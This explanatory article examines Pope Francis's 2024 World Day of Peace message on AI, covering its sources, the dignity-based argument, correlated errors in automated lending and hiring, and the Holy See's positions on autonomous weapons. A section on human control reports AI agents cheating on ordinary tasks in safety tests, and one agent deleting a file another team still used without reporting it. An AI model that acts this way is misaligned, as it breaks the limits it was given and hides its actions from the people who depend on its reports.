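# "Artificial Intelligence and Peace": Pope Francis's message for the 2024 World Day of Peace

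## What the message is and how it came about

*Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (2023) is Pope Francis's message for the Catholic Church's World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024. Francis, pope from 2013 until his death in 2025, argues that people should judge artificial intelligence by its effect on human dignity and justice. He asks for human oversight of weapons and urges states to adopt a binding international treaty on AI. A World Day of Peace message has moral force for those who accept the pope's moral authority, but no legal force. Within the Church, it ranks below an encyclical, the formal letter in which a pope sets out teaching.

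### The day and the sender

Paul VI (1967) began the World Day of Peace with *For the Observance of a Day of Peace*. He invited "all men of good will" to keep 1 January 1968 as a day of peace and hoped that they would repeat it every year. He did not want the day to belong to Catholics alone, and he thought the idea matched the wishes of governments and international bodies as well as churches. Already in this first message, he deplored the "frightful weapons of extermination" on which some nations spent enormous sums while others lacked the means to develop, and he wanted international organisations to have the authority their work required.

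Francis's message on AI was the fifty-seventh in the World Day of Peace series. He addressed it to heads of state and government, leaders of religions and civil society, and "all the men and women of our time". The Holy See sends the text to governments and international bodies.

The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church, and it conducts diplomacy as a state does. In January 2024, it had diplomatic relations with 184 states, the European Union and the Sovereign Military Order of Malta, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Informative Note on the diplomatic relations of the Holy See* (2024). The 2026 edition gives the same number of states.

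The Holy See has been a Permanent Observer State at the United Nations since 1964. The UN General Assembly set out its rights in *Participation of the Holy See in the work of the United Nations* (2004). Its delegates may speak in the general debate, reply to other speakers and circulate papers as official documents of the Assembly. They may co-sponsor a draft resolution only if it refers to the Holy See, and they may not vote or put forward candidates. The Holy See Mission, its delegation in New York, says the Holy See chose observer status mainly to stay neutral in political disputes.

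The Holy See can join treaties even though it is an observer at the United Nations. The General Assembly noted in 2004 that the Holy See was already a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, the main disarmament treaties and the Geneva Conventions. Francis's own government could therefore sign the treaty he was asking other governments for, but it could not vote on any Assembly resolution to start the negotiations.

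### From the announcement to the text

The Vatican announced the theme on 8 August 2023. McLellan (2023), in *Pope's peace day message to focus on ethical concerns over AI*, reported the statement from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, the Vatican department that deals with social questions. The department called for vigilance so that "a logic of violence and discrimination" would not take root in how people made and used AI, and harm the weakest. Three days earlier, the Spanish magazine *Vida Nueva* had published an interview in which Francis admitted that questions of AI "go over my head" because they had become so complex. He said he was relying on officials and experts who worked with another department, the Dicastery for Culture and Education.

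Francis signed the message on 8 December 2023, the same day of the year on which Paul VI had signed the first. The Vatican published it on 14 December, eighteen days before the observance. The text has eight numbered parts:

1. *The progress of science and technology as a path to peace*: human inventiveness as a gift from God
2. *The future of artificial intelligence: between promise and risk*: why technology is never neutral, and which values should guide it
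3. *The technology of the future: machines that "learn" by themselves*: unreliable output, disinformation and privacy
4. *The sense of limit in the technocratic paradigm*: what calculation cannot capture, and the habit of judging everything by efficiency
5. *Burning issues for ethics*: automated decisions on loans, jobs and asylum, along with surveillance and lost work
6. *Shall we turn swords into ploughshares?*: autonomous weapons, then peaceful uses of AI
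7. *Challenges for education*: critical thinking, above all among the young
8. *Challenges for the development of international law*: the treaty

Little of the message is about weapons or the treaty, the subjects it became known for. Francis discusses weapons in two paragraphs of part six and asks for the treaty in a single sentence of part eight. Most of the rest is moral argument.

### Where the ideas came from

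The message has sixteen footnotes, all citing Church documents. Two cite *Gaudium et Spes*, the Second Vatican Council's constitution on the Church in the modern world, and the other fourteen cite Francis himself.

He draws most on *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment, which he cites in five notes. He refers to it when he writes that new technical powers may endanger human survival, that technology is not neutral, and that an advance which worsens inequality is not true progress. He also uses it to criticise a system that "allies the economy with technology" and puts efficiency first. He thus applies an argument about industry and the natural world to software, with modest changes. He cites *Fratelli Tutti*, his 2020 encyclical on human fraternity, in three notes. Two concern the fears and the "culture of walls" that spread through new media, and the third supports the claim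 that international organisations can help states reach agreements and enforce them.

Two speeches are closer to the subject. One is *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly* (Francis, 2020), an address to the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's body for bioethics, which Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia read out for the pope on 28 February 2020. The message reuses whole phrases from it. Francis warned in the address that algorithms extract data from people's online traces and so allow others to control their "mental and relational habits" for commercial or political ends. Part two of the message repeats this warning almost word for word, without a footnote. He does footnote another borrowed warning, about knowledge and wealth accumulating in a few hands. The later version is milder, since inequalities that "expand enormously" in the English text of 2020 "could grow out of proportion"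 in the message.

The other speech is *Audience with participants in the "Minerva Dialogues" meeting* (Francis, 2023), given on 27 March 2023. The Minerva Dialogues bring engineers, business leaders, lawyers and philosophers together with Church officials and theologians in Rome each year. In this speech Francis listed the six values that he repeats in the message: "inclusion, transparency, security, equity, privacy and reliability". He was pleased in March that a consensus had formed around them, and in December he wrote that AI would benefit humanity only if people respected them and acted responsibly. He also carried over from the speech his objection to measuring a person by data and his wish to leave room for mercy and for the hope that people can change.

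Neither speech mentions weapons or a treaty. In March 2023 Francis went only as far as welcoming "the efforts of international organizations to regulate these technologies". In the message, the paragraphs on weapons have no footnotes, and neither does the sentence that asks for a treaty, although the sentences before and after it do. Compared with the sources he cites, the two requests to governments are the newest parts of the message.

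### "Algor-ethics" and the Rome Call

In the message, Francis asks for "an algor-ethics", meaning that ethical values should be built into algorithms from the start of research and kept in view through design, production and marketing. Paolo Benanti coined the term. A profile in America Magazine describes him as a Franciscan friar and professor at the Pontifical Gregorian University, with a background in engineering and a doctorate in moral theology, who advised Francis on AI. According to the Rome Call (2023), Benanti first used the word in a 2018 book on "algorethics and algocracy", as the opposite of domination by algorithms.

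Francis took up the word a year later in a speech about protecting children online, *Udienza ai partecipanti al Convegno "Promoting Digital Child Dignity"* (Francis, 2019). While discussing software that finds and removes illegal images, he appealed to computer engineers to develop algorithms ethically and to promote a new field, "algor-etica". The 2020 address broadened the idea, presenting algor-ethics as a bridge by which the principles of Catholic social teaching (he named dignity, justice, subsidiarity and solidarity) could enter technology through conversation among many disciplines. Before the message appeared, Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, also used the word in her speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 20 September 2023, when she called for global governance of AI.

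On the day Paglia read out the 2020 address, he signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary pledge that the Pontifical Academy for Life had promoted. The Rome Call's *The Call* lists the other first signatories as Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry. The signatories committed to six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. These principles overlap almost completely with the six values in the message.

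The Next Web pointed out that principles like those in the pledge were already common in corporate ethics programmes, including Microsoft's, and that critics saw these programmes as a way for technology companies to avoid government regulation. Francis seems to have seen at least part of the problem. In his address that day he called the pledge "an important step", but said that trusting the moral sense of researchers and developers was not enough, and he wanted new "intermediate social bodies" to represent users and educators. In the message he repeats the point about developers and asks for bodies that would examine ethical issues and protect people affected by AI. The treaty goes well beyond that, because a company can interpret a voluntary pledge for itself much more easily than it can a law.

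### The press conference

Four speakers presented the message in Rome on the morning of 14 December, and the Holy See Press Office's *Conferenza Stampa per la presentazione del Messaggio del Santo Padre Francesco* (2023) contains their prepared remarks. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who headed the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, spoke first. He described AI as a "sign of the times", a Church expression for a new human reality that believers must interpret in the light of the Gospel, and he insisted that Francis was "no luddite". His best argument contrasted AI with a hammer. Whether a hammer does good or harm depends on the person who swings it, and its maker's intentions hardly matter. Czerny said that AI carries its makers' values as well as those of its users. It is therefore wrong to treat AI as a mere tool and leave the ethics to its users.

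Czerny was also the only one of the four whose prepared remarks touched on war or treaties. He said military AI was what "we are most afraid of" because it takes human responsibility off the battlefield, and in the end only an algorithm pulls the trigger. He wanted effective rules within states, along with multilateral agreements and "binding treaties", whereas Francis had asked for a single treaty.

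Riccardo Lufrani, a Dominican friar who taught moral theology and the theology of technology at LUMSA University in Rome, gave the most speculative speech. He believed that AI was changing human reality at the level of being itself, and that philosophy and theology would have to develop new branches to keep up, or the technical mentality alone would shape society. He also spoke of a providential role for AI, which is much more confident than anything in the message, where Francis declines to presume that AI will turn out well.

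Barbara Caputo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin and co-founder of an AI company, spoke about access to computing hardware. She said that students who can train and run a model themselves learn something quite different from students who only hear about it, but that too few universities in the world have the computers for this. Supercomputers are expensive to build and power, and she added that they mostly serve private research and development, often even when they are publicly funded. She said people from every part of the world needed the technical training to speak with authority if everyone's voice was to count, as Francis wished.

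Caputo made the economic point more bluntly to reporters. Catholic News Service, in *AI must serve human potential, not compete against it, pope says* (2023), quoted her as saying that what was new about AI was the quantity of information collected on individuals and "the concentration of resources" in so few hands. She expected that as data, talent, money and computing power gathered in fewer organisations, profit would become their only or overriding motive. Francis had written in more general terms of knowledge and wealth accumulating in the hands of a few. Caputo's claim about motive is weaker than her claim about concentration, since a small organisation can pursue profit as hard as a large one.

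Mathieu Guillermin of the Catholic University of Lyon, who coordinated an international project on humanism and AI, spoke about what measurement leaves out. He granted that algorithms may reliably predict a diagnosis or a credit risk. As an example of their limits, he gave Google's weather model GraphCast, which forecasts natural phenomena without a theory of them. Guillermin thought that people do science to understand as well as to predict. He also worried that systems that recommend content may correctly predict what a person wants and still do harm, by confining that person to a profile and withholding anything unsettling.

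### How the press told it

The general press led with Francis's call for an international treaty on AI. CNN (2023) opened with this call and his phrase "technological dictatorship", and CBS News, in *Pope Francis calls for global treaty to regulate artificial intelligence*, put both in its headline. Catholic outlets emphasized other points. Catholic News Service highlighted the line that AI should serve human potential and not compete with it. Campisi's *Cardinal Czerny*, a report for the Vatican's news service, discussed regulation only after human dignity, work and education.

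CNN presented "technological dictatorship" as something AI might cause, a threat to peace and democracy, and a reader could easily picture a regime of machines or of surveillance. Francis used the phrase in part four, in a passage about people who try to overcome every limit through technology and so "risk losing control over ourselves". Two sentences later, he mentions the danger to democratic societies and connects it with inequality and with knowledge and wealth in few hands. CNN's version is defensible as a summary, but it places the fault with AI rather than with people.

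Both broadcasters recalled a fake, AI-generated photograph of Francis in a white puffer jacket that had spread across the internet earlier in 2023. CBS News said this made his appeal "somewhat personal". Francis does not mention the picture in the message, where his concerns about false content involve disinformation campaigns, elections and public trust.

Days before the message came out, European Union negotiators had also reached a provisional deal on the AI Act, which CBS News described as the world's first comprehensive set of AI rules. The timing made the pope's appeal look topical, though the Vatican had announced the theme four months earlier. CBS News also noted that Francis had said little about what his proposed treaty should contain, beyond that it should be global and should encourage good practices as well as prevent harmful ones. Caputo told reporters at the press conference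 that the European rules and the executive order US President Joe Biden had issued in October already agreed on some basic ethical points and definitions, and that this gave anyone who wanted to produce AI "a common regulatory base".

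## The argument on human dignity, justice and the limits of technology

Francis makes his moral argument across parts 1 to 5 and part 7 of the message. Set out in order, it has seven steps:

1. God made people in his own image, and human intelligence expresses the dignity this gives them. Science and technology are products of that intelligence, and they better humanity insofar as they bring more order, fraternity and freedom.
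2. Technology is never neutral. The values of researchers and designers, and of the culture around them, shape the direction it takes.
3. AI systems are "fragmentary". They imitate or reproduce certain functions of human intelligence, and an "unbridgeable gap" separates them from the human person.
4. They are also "socio-technical systems". The effect of a system depends on its design, on the aims and interests of its owners and developers, and on where people use it.
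5. Nobody can therefore presume that AI will turn out well, or that developers will act ethically of their own accord. Society needs bodies that examine the ethical issues and protect people's rights.
6. Human dignity and fraternity must be the test of a new technology before anyone uses it. A development that worsens inequality and conflict is not progress.
7. Schools and universities must teach critical thinking, above all to the young, so that people can judge what AI systems produce.

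A reader without religious belief can accept much of this, including the claims about designers' values and owners' interests. But facts about how technology works cannot show that dignity should be the standard for judging it. Francis takes that standard from the belief that God created people in his image. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a doctrinal note on artificial and human intelligence that two Vatican departments issued with his approval, offers other readers another route to this standard through human rights, which it calls "an important point of convergence".

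The argument depends least on the claim that AI is fragmentary. Even if a machine could match a person at every task, a bank could still use it unjustly, and the test would still apply.

According to Catholic News Service, Cardinal Czerny summarized the test for reporters by saying AI was acceptable if it served the common good, protected the value of the human person and promoted fundamental rights. He did not say who should decide, or what should happen when these aims conflict. For example, a system that catches benefit fraud may serve the common good but treat some of the people it flags unjustly.

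The timing of the test is also a problem, because Francis wants people to apply it before they use a technology but holds that the technology's effects depend on how they use it. The Vatican conceded in the 2025 note that people cannot always predict these effects at the start, and it asked everyone from individual users to international organisations to respond as the effects became clear.

### From injustice to conflict

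Francis links unfair software to war, which gives him a reason to discuss mortgages in a message about peace. In part 3, he lists discrimination, interference in elections, surveillance, digital exclusion and growing individualism, and warns that they "risk fueling conflicts". In part 4, he connects inequality with danger to democratic societies and peaceful coexistence. In part 5, he adds that systems which rank citizens could lead to "power conflicts", because they sort real people.

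Francis presents this causal claim as a possibility, using the words "risk" and "could", and cites no case in which an unfair algorithm led to violence.

Catholic teaching offers another link that needs no such evidence. The Vatican explains in the note that peace is more than the absence of war. It is the work of justice and, in Augustine's words, "the tranquility of order". By this definition, a society that sorts people unjustly already lacks peace, even without war. Francis uses the same idea at the end of the message, where he calls peace the fruit of relationships that recognise other people's dignity. The definition makes AI directly a matter of peace, but a government cannot use it to judge whether AI makes war more likely.

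### Efficiency and the "sense of limit"

Francis blames much of the injustice on the technocratic paradigm, his name for a mentality that judges everything by efficiency and control and joins economic power to technology. The Vatican's 2025 note gives the example of using AI to decide who receives medical treatment mainly on grounds of cost or efficiency. Even if the calculation is correct, it is wrong to let it settle the question.

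Francis answers this mentality with a "sense of limit" that applies to both knowledge and people. He argues that algorithms give statistical approximations and that some part of reality always escapes measurement. He also argues that people, who are mortal, find fulfilment by accepting their limits and receiving it "as a gift". The first claim does not establish the second, since a scientist can admit that every forecast has a margin of error and still hope to abolish ageing. The second claim depends on the religious belief that fulfilment is a gift, which many readers will not share. Francis objects to the wish to overcome every limit, but he does not oppose medicine, and he gives thanks for technology that has remedied "countless ills".

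Francis never defines "technological dictatorship", but in this context it means that people who seek absolute freedom through technology bring themselves under its control.

### The cases

In part 5, Francis imagines AI systems that decide whether a person gets a mortgage, a job, asylum or social assistance, or that estimate how likely a convicted person is to reoffend. He puts this "in the future", although employers were already screening applicants with algorithms. He worries that such systems remove "different levels of mediation", presumably people such as loan officers and judges who once reviewed each case. Without them, a systematic error is repeated across many cases, and individual injustices add up to social inequality.

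Francis has a further objection to predicting how people will behave, which would hold even if better data made the predictions accurate and unbiased. He writes that algorithms must not set aside mercy and forgiveness or take away a person's chance to change. Parole boards also judge people by their records, so the objection makes most sense as a demand that some human remain free to look past the record.

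Francis criticises social credit systems, which rank citizens by their conduct, out of the same concern. He says a person's uniqueness must not be identified "with a set of data". He also describes software that manipulates people by fixing their options in advance or arranging the information they see. His firmest legal claim in these parts of the message is that producers, deployers and governments all bear "clear legal responsibility" for such manipulation.

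Francis fears that AI in the workplace will benefit a few while many become poorer, and he wants job security and just wages to be an international priority. The Vatican later added that AI can make the remaining jobs worse by deskilling workers, watching them and forcing them to keep pace with machines.

Francis is concerned about disinformation because fluent text may be false. Campaigns that use such text spread false news and weaken trust in the media. In the note, the Vatican distinguished accidental falsehoods from deliberate "deepfakes" and warned that fake media lead people to doubt even what they see and hear.

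### When every lender uses the same model

When institutions automate decisions with the same model, they can all make the same errors. Suppose 1,000 people all deserve a loan and each applies to the same ten lenders, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the lenders err independently, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If they all use one model, they all reject the same 100 people.

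| Expected result for 1,000 deserving applicants | Ten independent lenders | Ten lenders with one model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with at least one wrong rejection | about 651 | 100 |
| People whom all ten lenders reject | practically none | 100 |

Francis writes that systemic errors "can easily multiply". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers several banks that rely on one model, and concludes that trying another bank then protects an applicant far less than one would expect. In this example the number of errors stays the same, and the harm comes from their being concentrated on the same people.

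Real decisions fall between these extremes, and the best evidence comes from hiring. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used one vendor, pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played online games. Pymetrics kept the results for 330 days and reused them for later applications. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms rejected 4% from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

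For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies with no single vendor in common. Total rejections in that experiment matched what independent decisions would produce. The excess in the pymetrics data therefore probably comes from the shared vendor, although the datasets differ in other ways, such as the kinds of job. The researchers did not test whether the games predict good work, so their count of rejections does not show which were mistaken.

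Employers that buy from different vendors may still turn down the same applicants. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) modelled a job market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants. About 20% of the applicants still got no interview anywhere. This measure ignored how well applicants suited the job, so some of those left out may have been poor candidates.

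Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the worry about exclusion is overstated. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten go without, whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Once the first firm has hired its favourite, the runner-up moves to the top of the next firm's list. A shared algorithm therefore changes who goes without a job, but not how many people do. It may also make discrimination easier to find, since there is only one ranking to inspect.

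The argument works where the number of places is fixed. Loans are different, because when ten banks wrongly refuse a sound borrower, the money need not go to anyone else. The same is true of asylum, unless a state caps admissions. Francis's concern is therefore stronger for mortgages and asylum than for jobs. Hedden and Raghavan also concede that a shared system may keep choosing familiar candidates and never learn that it misjudged the others. This is close to Francis's point about people who never get the chance to show that they have changed.

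The hiring study also bears on Francis's call for algor-ethics. The argument is that technology is never neutral, so people should deliberately choose the values that will enter a system during design anyway. Pymetrics tried to do something like this by removing bias from each model. Even so, Bommasani and colleagues found that 10.6% of positions failed a standard American test for discrimination against Black applicants, although the combined figures for all positions passed. A position fails if a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate and the gap is statistically significant.

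Designing one model carefully also does not address the harm that arises when many employers depend on the same vendor. Someone has to look at the effects across employers, and this need supports the independent bodies Francis requests more than it supports algor-ethics.

### Is AI only "fragmentary"?

Francis wrote in 2023 that AI systems "can only imitate or reproduce certain functions of human intelligence". On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results produced by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to find even slightly better approximations than existing methods give. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. A computer had checked the proof,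 but the day after its release hardly anyone understood it.

In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The computer-checkable version runs to 17.4 million lines, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Francis's statement that AI systems can only "imitate or reproduce certain functions of human intelligence" has aged badly as a claim about capability. "Imitate" and "reproduce" suggest a human original, but when AI produced a new mathematical proof, there was no human proof to copy. "Certain functions" is still accurate, since mathematics is only one function of intelligence, but that limit is less reassuring each year.

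Francis was probably making a claim about personhood. He describes a gap between the human person and AI systems "however amazing and powerful", so he had already allowed for impressive machines. In 2025 the Vatican explained that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, relationships and moral life, while in AI the word refers to performing tasks. It added in a footnote that a future AI which appeared truly intelligent would still be "functional in nature".

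In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics redefine what counts each time AI succeeds. The complaint does not apply to the claim about personhood, because the Vatican had put that claim in writing before the proofs of 2026. But since no achievement could refute the claim, it cannot be used to predict what AI will be unable to do. The Vatican sometimes uses it that way, as when it writes that a "logical-mathematical framework" imposes inherent limits on AI, or that human thought is a creative process that "eludes programming". Those statements can be tested against evidence, and the proofs count against the one about creativity.

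Functionalist philosophers, who define a mental state by what it does, reject the distinction. They would say that a system understood if it did everything that understanding does. The Vatican opposes this view, but it also uses "functionalist" for a separate idea, the habit of valuing people by the work they can perform. A functionalist about the mind can still believe that an unconscious patient has the same worth as anyone else.

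Alan Turing answered a religious version of the objection in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, which the Vatican cites. To the claim that only an immortal soul can think, he replied that God could presumably give a machine a soul if he wished. The Vatican has an answer because its case also rests on the body. It describes body and soul as a single nature, and human understanding as growing through illness, affection and other bodily experience. Turing's reply does not address this point, and leaves open whether all understanding needs a body or human understanding merely happens to have one.

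A columnist in the National Catholic Reporter called the phrase "artificial intelligence" "a kind of oxymoron". The phrase is contradictory only if intelligence is defined as a faculty of the whole person rather than as the ability to solve problems.

### Who sets the purposes

Francis also assumes that people will continue to determine or enable the purposes of machines. He fears that people will lose control of themselves, but does not discuss AI escaping human control. His one reference to human survival, in part 1, concerns technology in general.

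Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026, gives a reason to doubt this assumption. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and describes one failure in which an agent told to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, without reporting it. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that it found cheating in all its capability evaluations.

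In these tests people still chose the task, so Francis is right about where the purpose came from. But the agents sometimes pursued it in ways that nobody intended. Francis discusses giving a machine a purpose, but not the separate problem of getting it to respect what people meant. The large differences between models suggest that developers can reduce this problem, though no model avoided it entirely.

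Filipović, a professor of social ethics at the University of Vienna, describes *Antiqua et Nova* as a summary of earlier Vatican statements. *Antiqua et Nova* goes further than the message on human control of AI. The Vatican still holds that AI systems pursue goals people have assigned, but adds that human control "may effectively diminish" as the systems learn more independently. It also says that people who use AI and follow its results are responsible for the power they have delegated. This addresses Francis's fear that automated decisions would conceal responsibility.

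The note discusses catastrophic risk in its section on warfare. The Vatican says some AI researchers see an "existential risk" that AI might act in ways that threaten whole regions or humanity itself, and that this danger "demands serious attention". It considers misuse by malicious people "more immediate and pressing", because AI is "an extension of human power" and people have abused power in the past.

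This ranking is reasonable for harm that is already happening. It is less convincing as a judgement about the largest risks, because the Vatican does not compare how likely or how severe the dangers are. The ranking is also hard to reconcile with the note's own warning about control, because people can still direct an extension of human power. And because the Vatican discusses catastrophe under warfare, it says little about how an AI system with no military purpose might cause one.

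## Autonomous weapons: from human oversight to a call for a ban

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once someone has activated them, select and attack targets without further human decision. In part 6 of the message, Francis argues about them in four steps:

1. Weapons that people control from a distance have dulled the sense of the devastation they cause and of responsibility for using them. The result is an "even more cold and detached approach" to war.
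2. An autonomous weapon can never be a morally responsible subject.
3. Human moral judgment is more than a set of algorithms, and nobody can reduce it to programming a machine.
4. It is therefore imperative to ensure "adequate, meaningful and consistent" human oversight of weapon systems.

The conclusion depends on a premise Francis does not state, that every killing needs someone who can answer for it. A rifle is not a morally responsible subject either, but nobody objects to rifles on that ground, because a person fires them. With this premise, the conclusion follows, because some human must be able to answer for a death if the weapon cannot.

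The premise does not settle how closely involved that human has to be. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon could accept responsibility for everything it does afterwards without watching it. The first step of the argument also raises a problem for the last, because Francis thinks distance weakens the sense of responsibility even in the pilot of a remote-controlled drone, who has full control of it. Human oversight would give a court someone to question, but it would not remove this detachment.

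Francis adds that sophisticated weapons may end up in the wrong hands and make terrorist attacks easier. Human oversight would not prevent this, since terrorists can supervise their weapons too. He also writes that the most advanced technology should not "facilitate the violent resolution of conflicts". Read literally, this would rule out supervised weapons as well, but he does not turn it into a rule. His only firm requirement is oversight. He does not ask for a ban on autonomous weapons or for a moratorium, an agreed pause while states negotiate rules.

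### Would machines obey the laws of war better?

The legal scholar Mauri, in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes why supporters of these weapons expect them to make war more humane. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. A machine might perceive more of the battlefield than a soldier can, and it would not shoot out of panic or revenge. If machines killed fewer civilians, insisting on a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths.

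Many opponents of autonomous weapons argue that the technology is not good enough. Mauri points out that this argument fails as soon as machines perform as well as people.

The reply based on responsibility does not depend on how often autonomous weapons make mistakes. A court can try a soldier who knowingly shoots a civilian. When an autonomous weapon kills one, the commander may not have chosen the target, the programmer may not have foreseen the situation, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Such weapons could therefore reduce the number of unlawful deaths while increasing the number for which nobody can be held responsible. Governments could make the commander legally liable for whatever the weapon does, but punishing a commander who could not have foreseen the attack looks unfair, so there may still be nobody who can fairly be held responsible.

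The Holy See would object to autonomous weapons even without this gap. Mauri imagines a machine that lawfully kills an enemy combatant, with no doubt about who is responsible. The Holy See's objection would be that no person made that particular decision. Its representative Monsignor Tomasi told states in 2014 that decisions over life and death call for compassion and insight, which are "neither replaceable nor programmable". In a 2015 paper, the Holy See added that only humans can break the letter of a rule to protect its spirit. A machine holds its fire only if one of its conditions changes, even in a case where a soldier might choose to let the enemy go.

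Mauri objects that the law does not require anyone to spare a legitimate target, so the appeal to mercy has moral weight at best. The discretion that allows a soldier to show mercy also allows cruelty. Tomasi conceded that people apply these qualities imperfectly in the heat of war.

Mauri suggests that the Martens Clause, an old provision of the laws of war, might connect morality to law. Where no specific rule exists, it protects people under the "laws of humanity" and the "public conscience". Balestrero (2024), the Holy See's observer in Geneva, echoed the clause in *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*, telling government experts that a growing "conscience publique" about military AI "cannot be ignored". But the clause is an uncertain basis for a ban because states would first have to agree on what the public conscience condemns.

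### Wording that the diplomats had already used

The Holy See's diplomats had already used much of the wording in Francis's paragraphs on weapons. The National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots* (2024) quotes a 2021 statement by the Holy See's ambassador in Geneva that human moral judgment "is more than a complex collection of algorithms". Francis repeats this half of the sentence word for word. Balestrero traces the same idea to a paper the Holy See submitted in December 2021 to a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons.

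At that conference Monsignor John Putzer, the Holy See's chargé d'affaires in Geneva, called for "adequate, meaningful, and consistent human supervision" of weapons. According to Zengarini, in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*, he also explained the three adjectives, which Francis does not:

- **Adequate** supervision preserves ethical principles and ensures that people obey the laws of war.
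- **Meaningful** supervision lets concern for the human person guide research, development and use, even where no specific law applies.
- **Consistent** supervision means that a weapon can never contradict the main purpose its human commanders have set.

Putzer's account of "meaningful" is too general to show whether a particular officer's supervision is good enough. The Holy See was more exact in a 2016 paper, which Mauri summarises. It held that humans have significant control if they can call off a particular sortie, the operator knows well everything the machine might do, and the surroundings are "perfectly circumscribed and known". Few battlefields would meet the last condition, so requiring oversight this strict comes close to a ban.

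Putzer also wanted negotiations on a legally binding instrument and a moratorium in the meantime. The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* reports that Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Holy See's foreign minister, repeated both requests at the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2023. Francis signed his message ten weeks later and published it in December. It repeats Gallagher's sentence about oversight, with the same three adjectives, but leaves out the moratorium and the weapons treaty.

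On autonomous weapons, the message restates the Holy See's earlier position in a milder form. *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (Catholic News Agency, 2018) reports that in November 2018 Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič urged the CCW's members to prohibit LAWS, as they had prohibited other weapons. Francis does not explain why he left out the call for a ban. He may have expected the treaty he proposed on AI "in its many forms" to cover weapons too.

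### How the pope caught up with his diplomats

The message gave the Holy See's diplomats a papal text to quote. Merlo (2024), in *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons*, reports that Balestrero cited it to government experts in Geneva in March 2024, while urging them to prioritize prohibiting and regulating such weapons. A month later in New York, the Holy See's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* (2024) credited the sentence on oversight to Francis in a footnote, although Gallagher had spoken the same words in September 2023.

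In a speech to G7 leaders on 14 June 2024, which Balestrero quotes, Francis himself urged them to reconsider developing lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use". He said this would start with a commitment to "ever greater and proper human control", and that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. In December 2023 he had asked only for human oversight, which he now presented as the first step towards a ban.

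He also explained his claim about moral judgment more clearly to the G7. He said that machines make technical choices between options, while human beings can decide, which means weighing the values and duties at stake as well as the outcome. A better targeting algorithm would therefore not satisfy him, because it would improve only the technical choice.

A ban overlaps with a requirement that every weapon have human oversight, since that requirement already forbids weapons that have none. Later in 2024 the Holy See backed a call that combines the two ideas, the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty, by 2026, to prohibit LAWS that function "without human control or oversight". A requirement of oversight might still allow a weapon that selects human targets by itself while an officer watches and can stop it, but a ban on machines that target people would not.

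After the G7 address, the diplomats kept up their older requests:

- On 26 August 2024, Balestrero asked for an immediate moratorium and a "solid legally binding instrument". He complained that battlefields were becoming testing grounds, and he wanted states to clarify what they meant by "appropriate control" and "human judgement".
- On 22 May 2025, the Holy See (2025) again supported a treaty prohibiting LAWS by 2026.
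- On 25 September 2025, in a statement to the UN Security Council, the Holy See (2025) repeated the call for a moratorium and added a warning that AI in nuclear command and control brings new, unknown risks.
- In February 2026, Monsignor Daniel Pacho told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that states should establish a moratorium immediately. Crux (2026) shows him quoting the message's phrase about a "cold and detached approach".

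Crux contrasted Pacho's speech with a January memo in which the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted the armed forces to "more fully incorporate AI and Autonomy" into planning and tactics.

On 30 October 2026, Francis's successor, Leo XIV, took up the call for a ban. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, reports that he encouraged the states about to meet in Geneva to "take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons". His reason was still that decisions about life, freedom and force must remain under "effective, informed, and responsible" human oversight, and "for this reason", he said, AI must be "disarmed". "Informed" is a useful addition, because a person can have the power to stop an attack but lack the facts that would show why they should.

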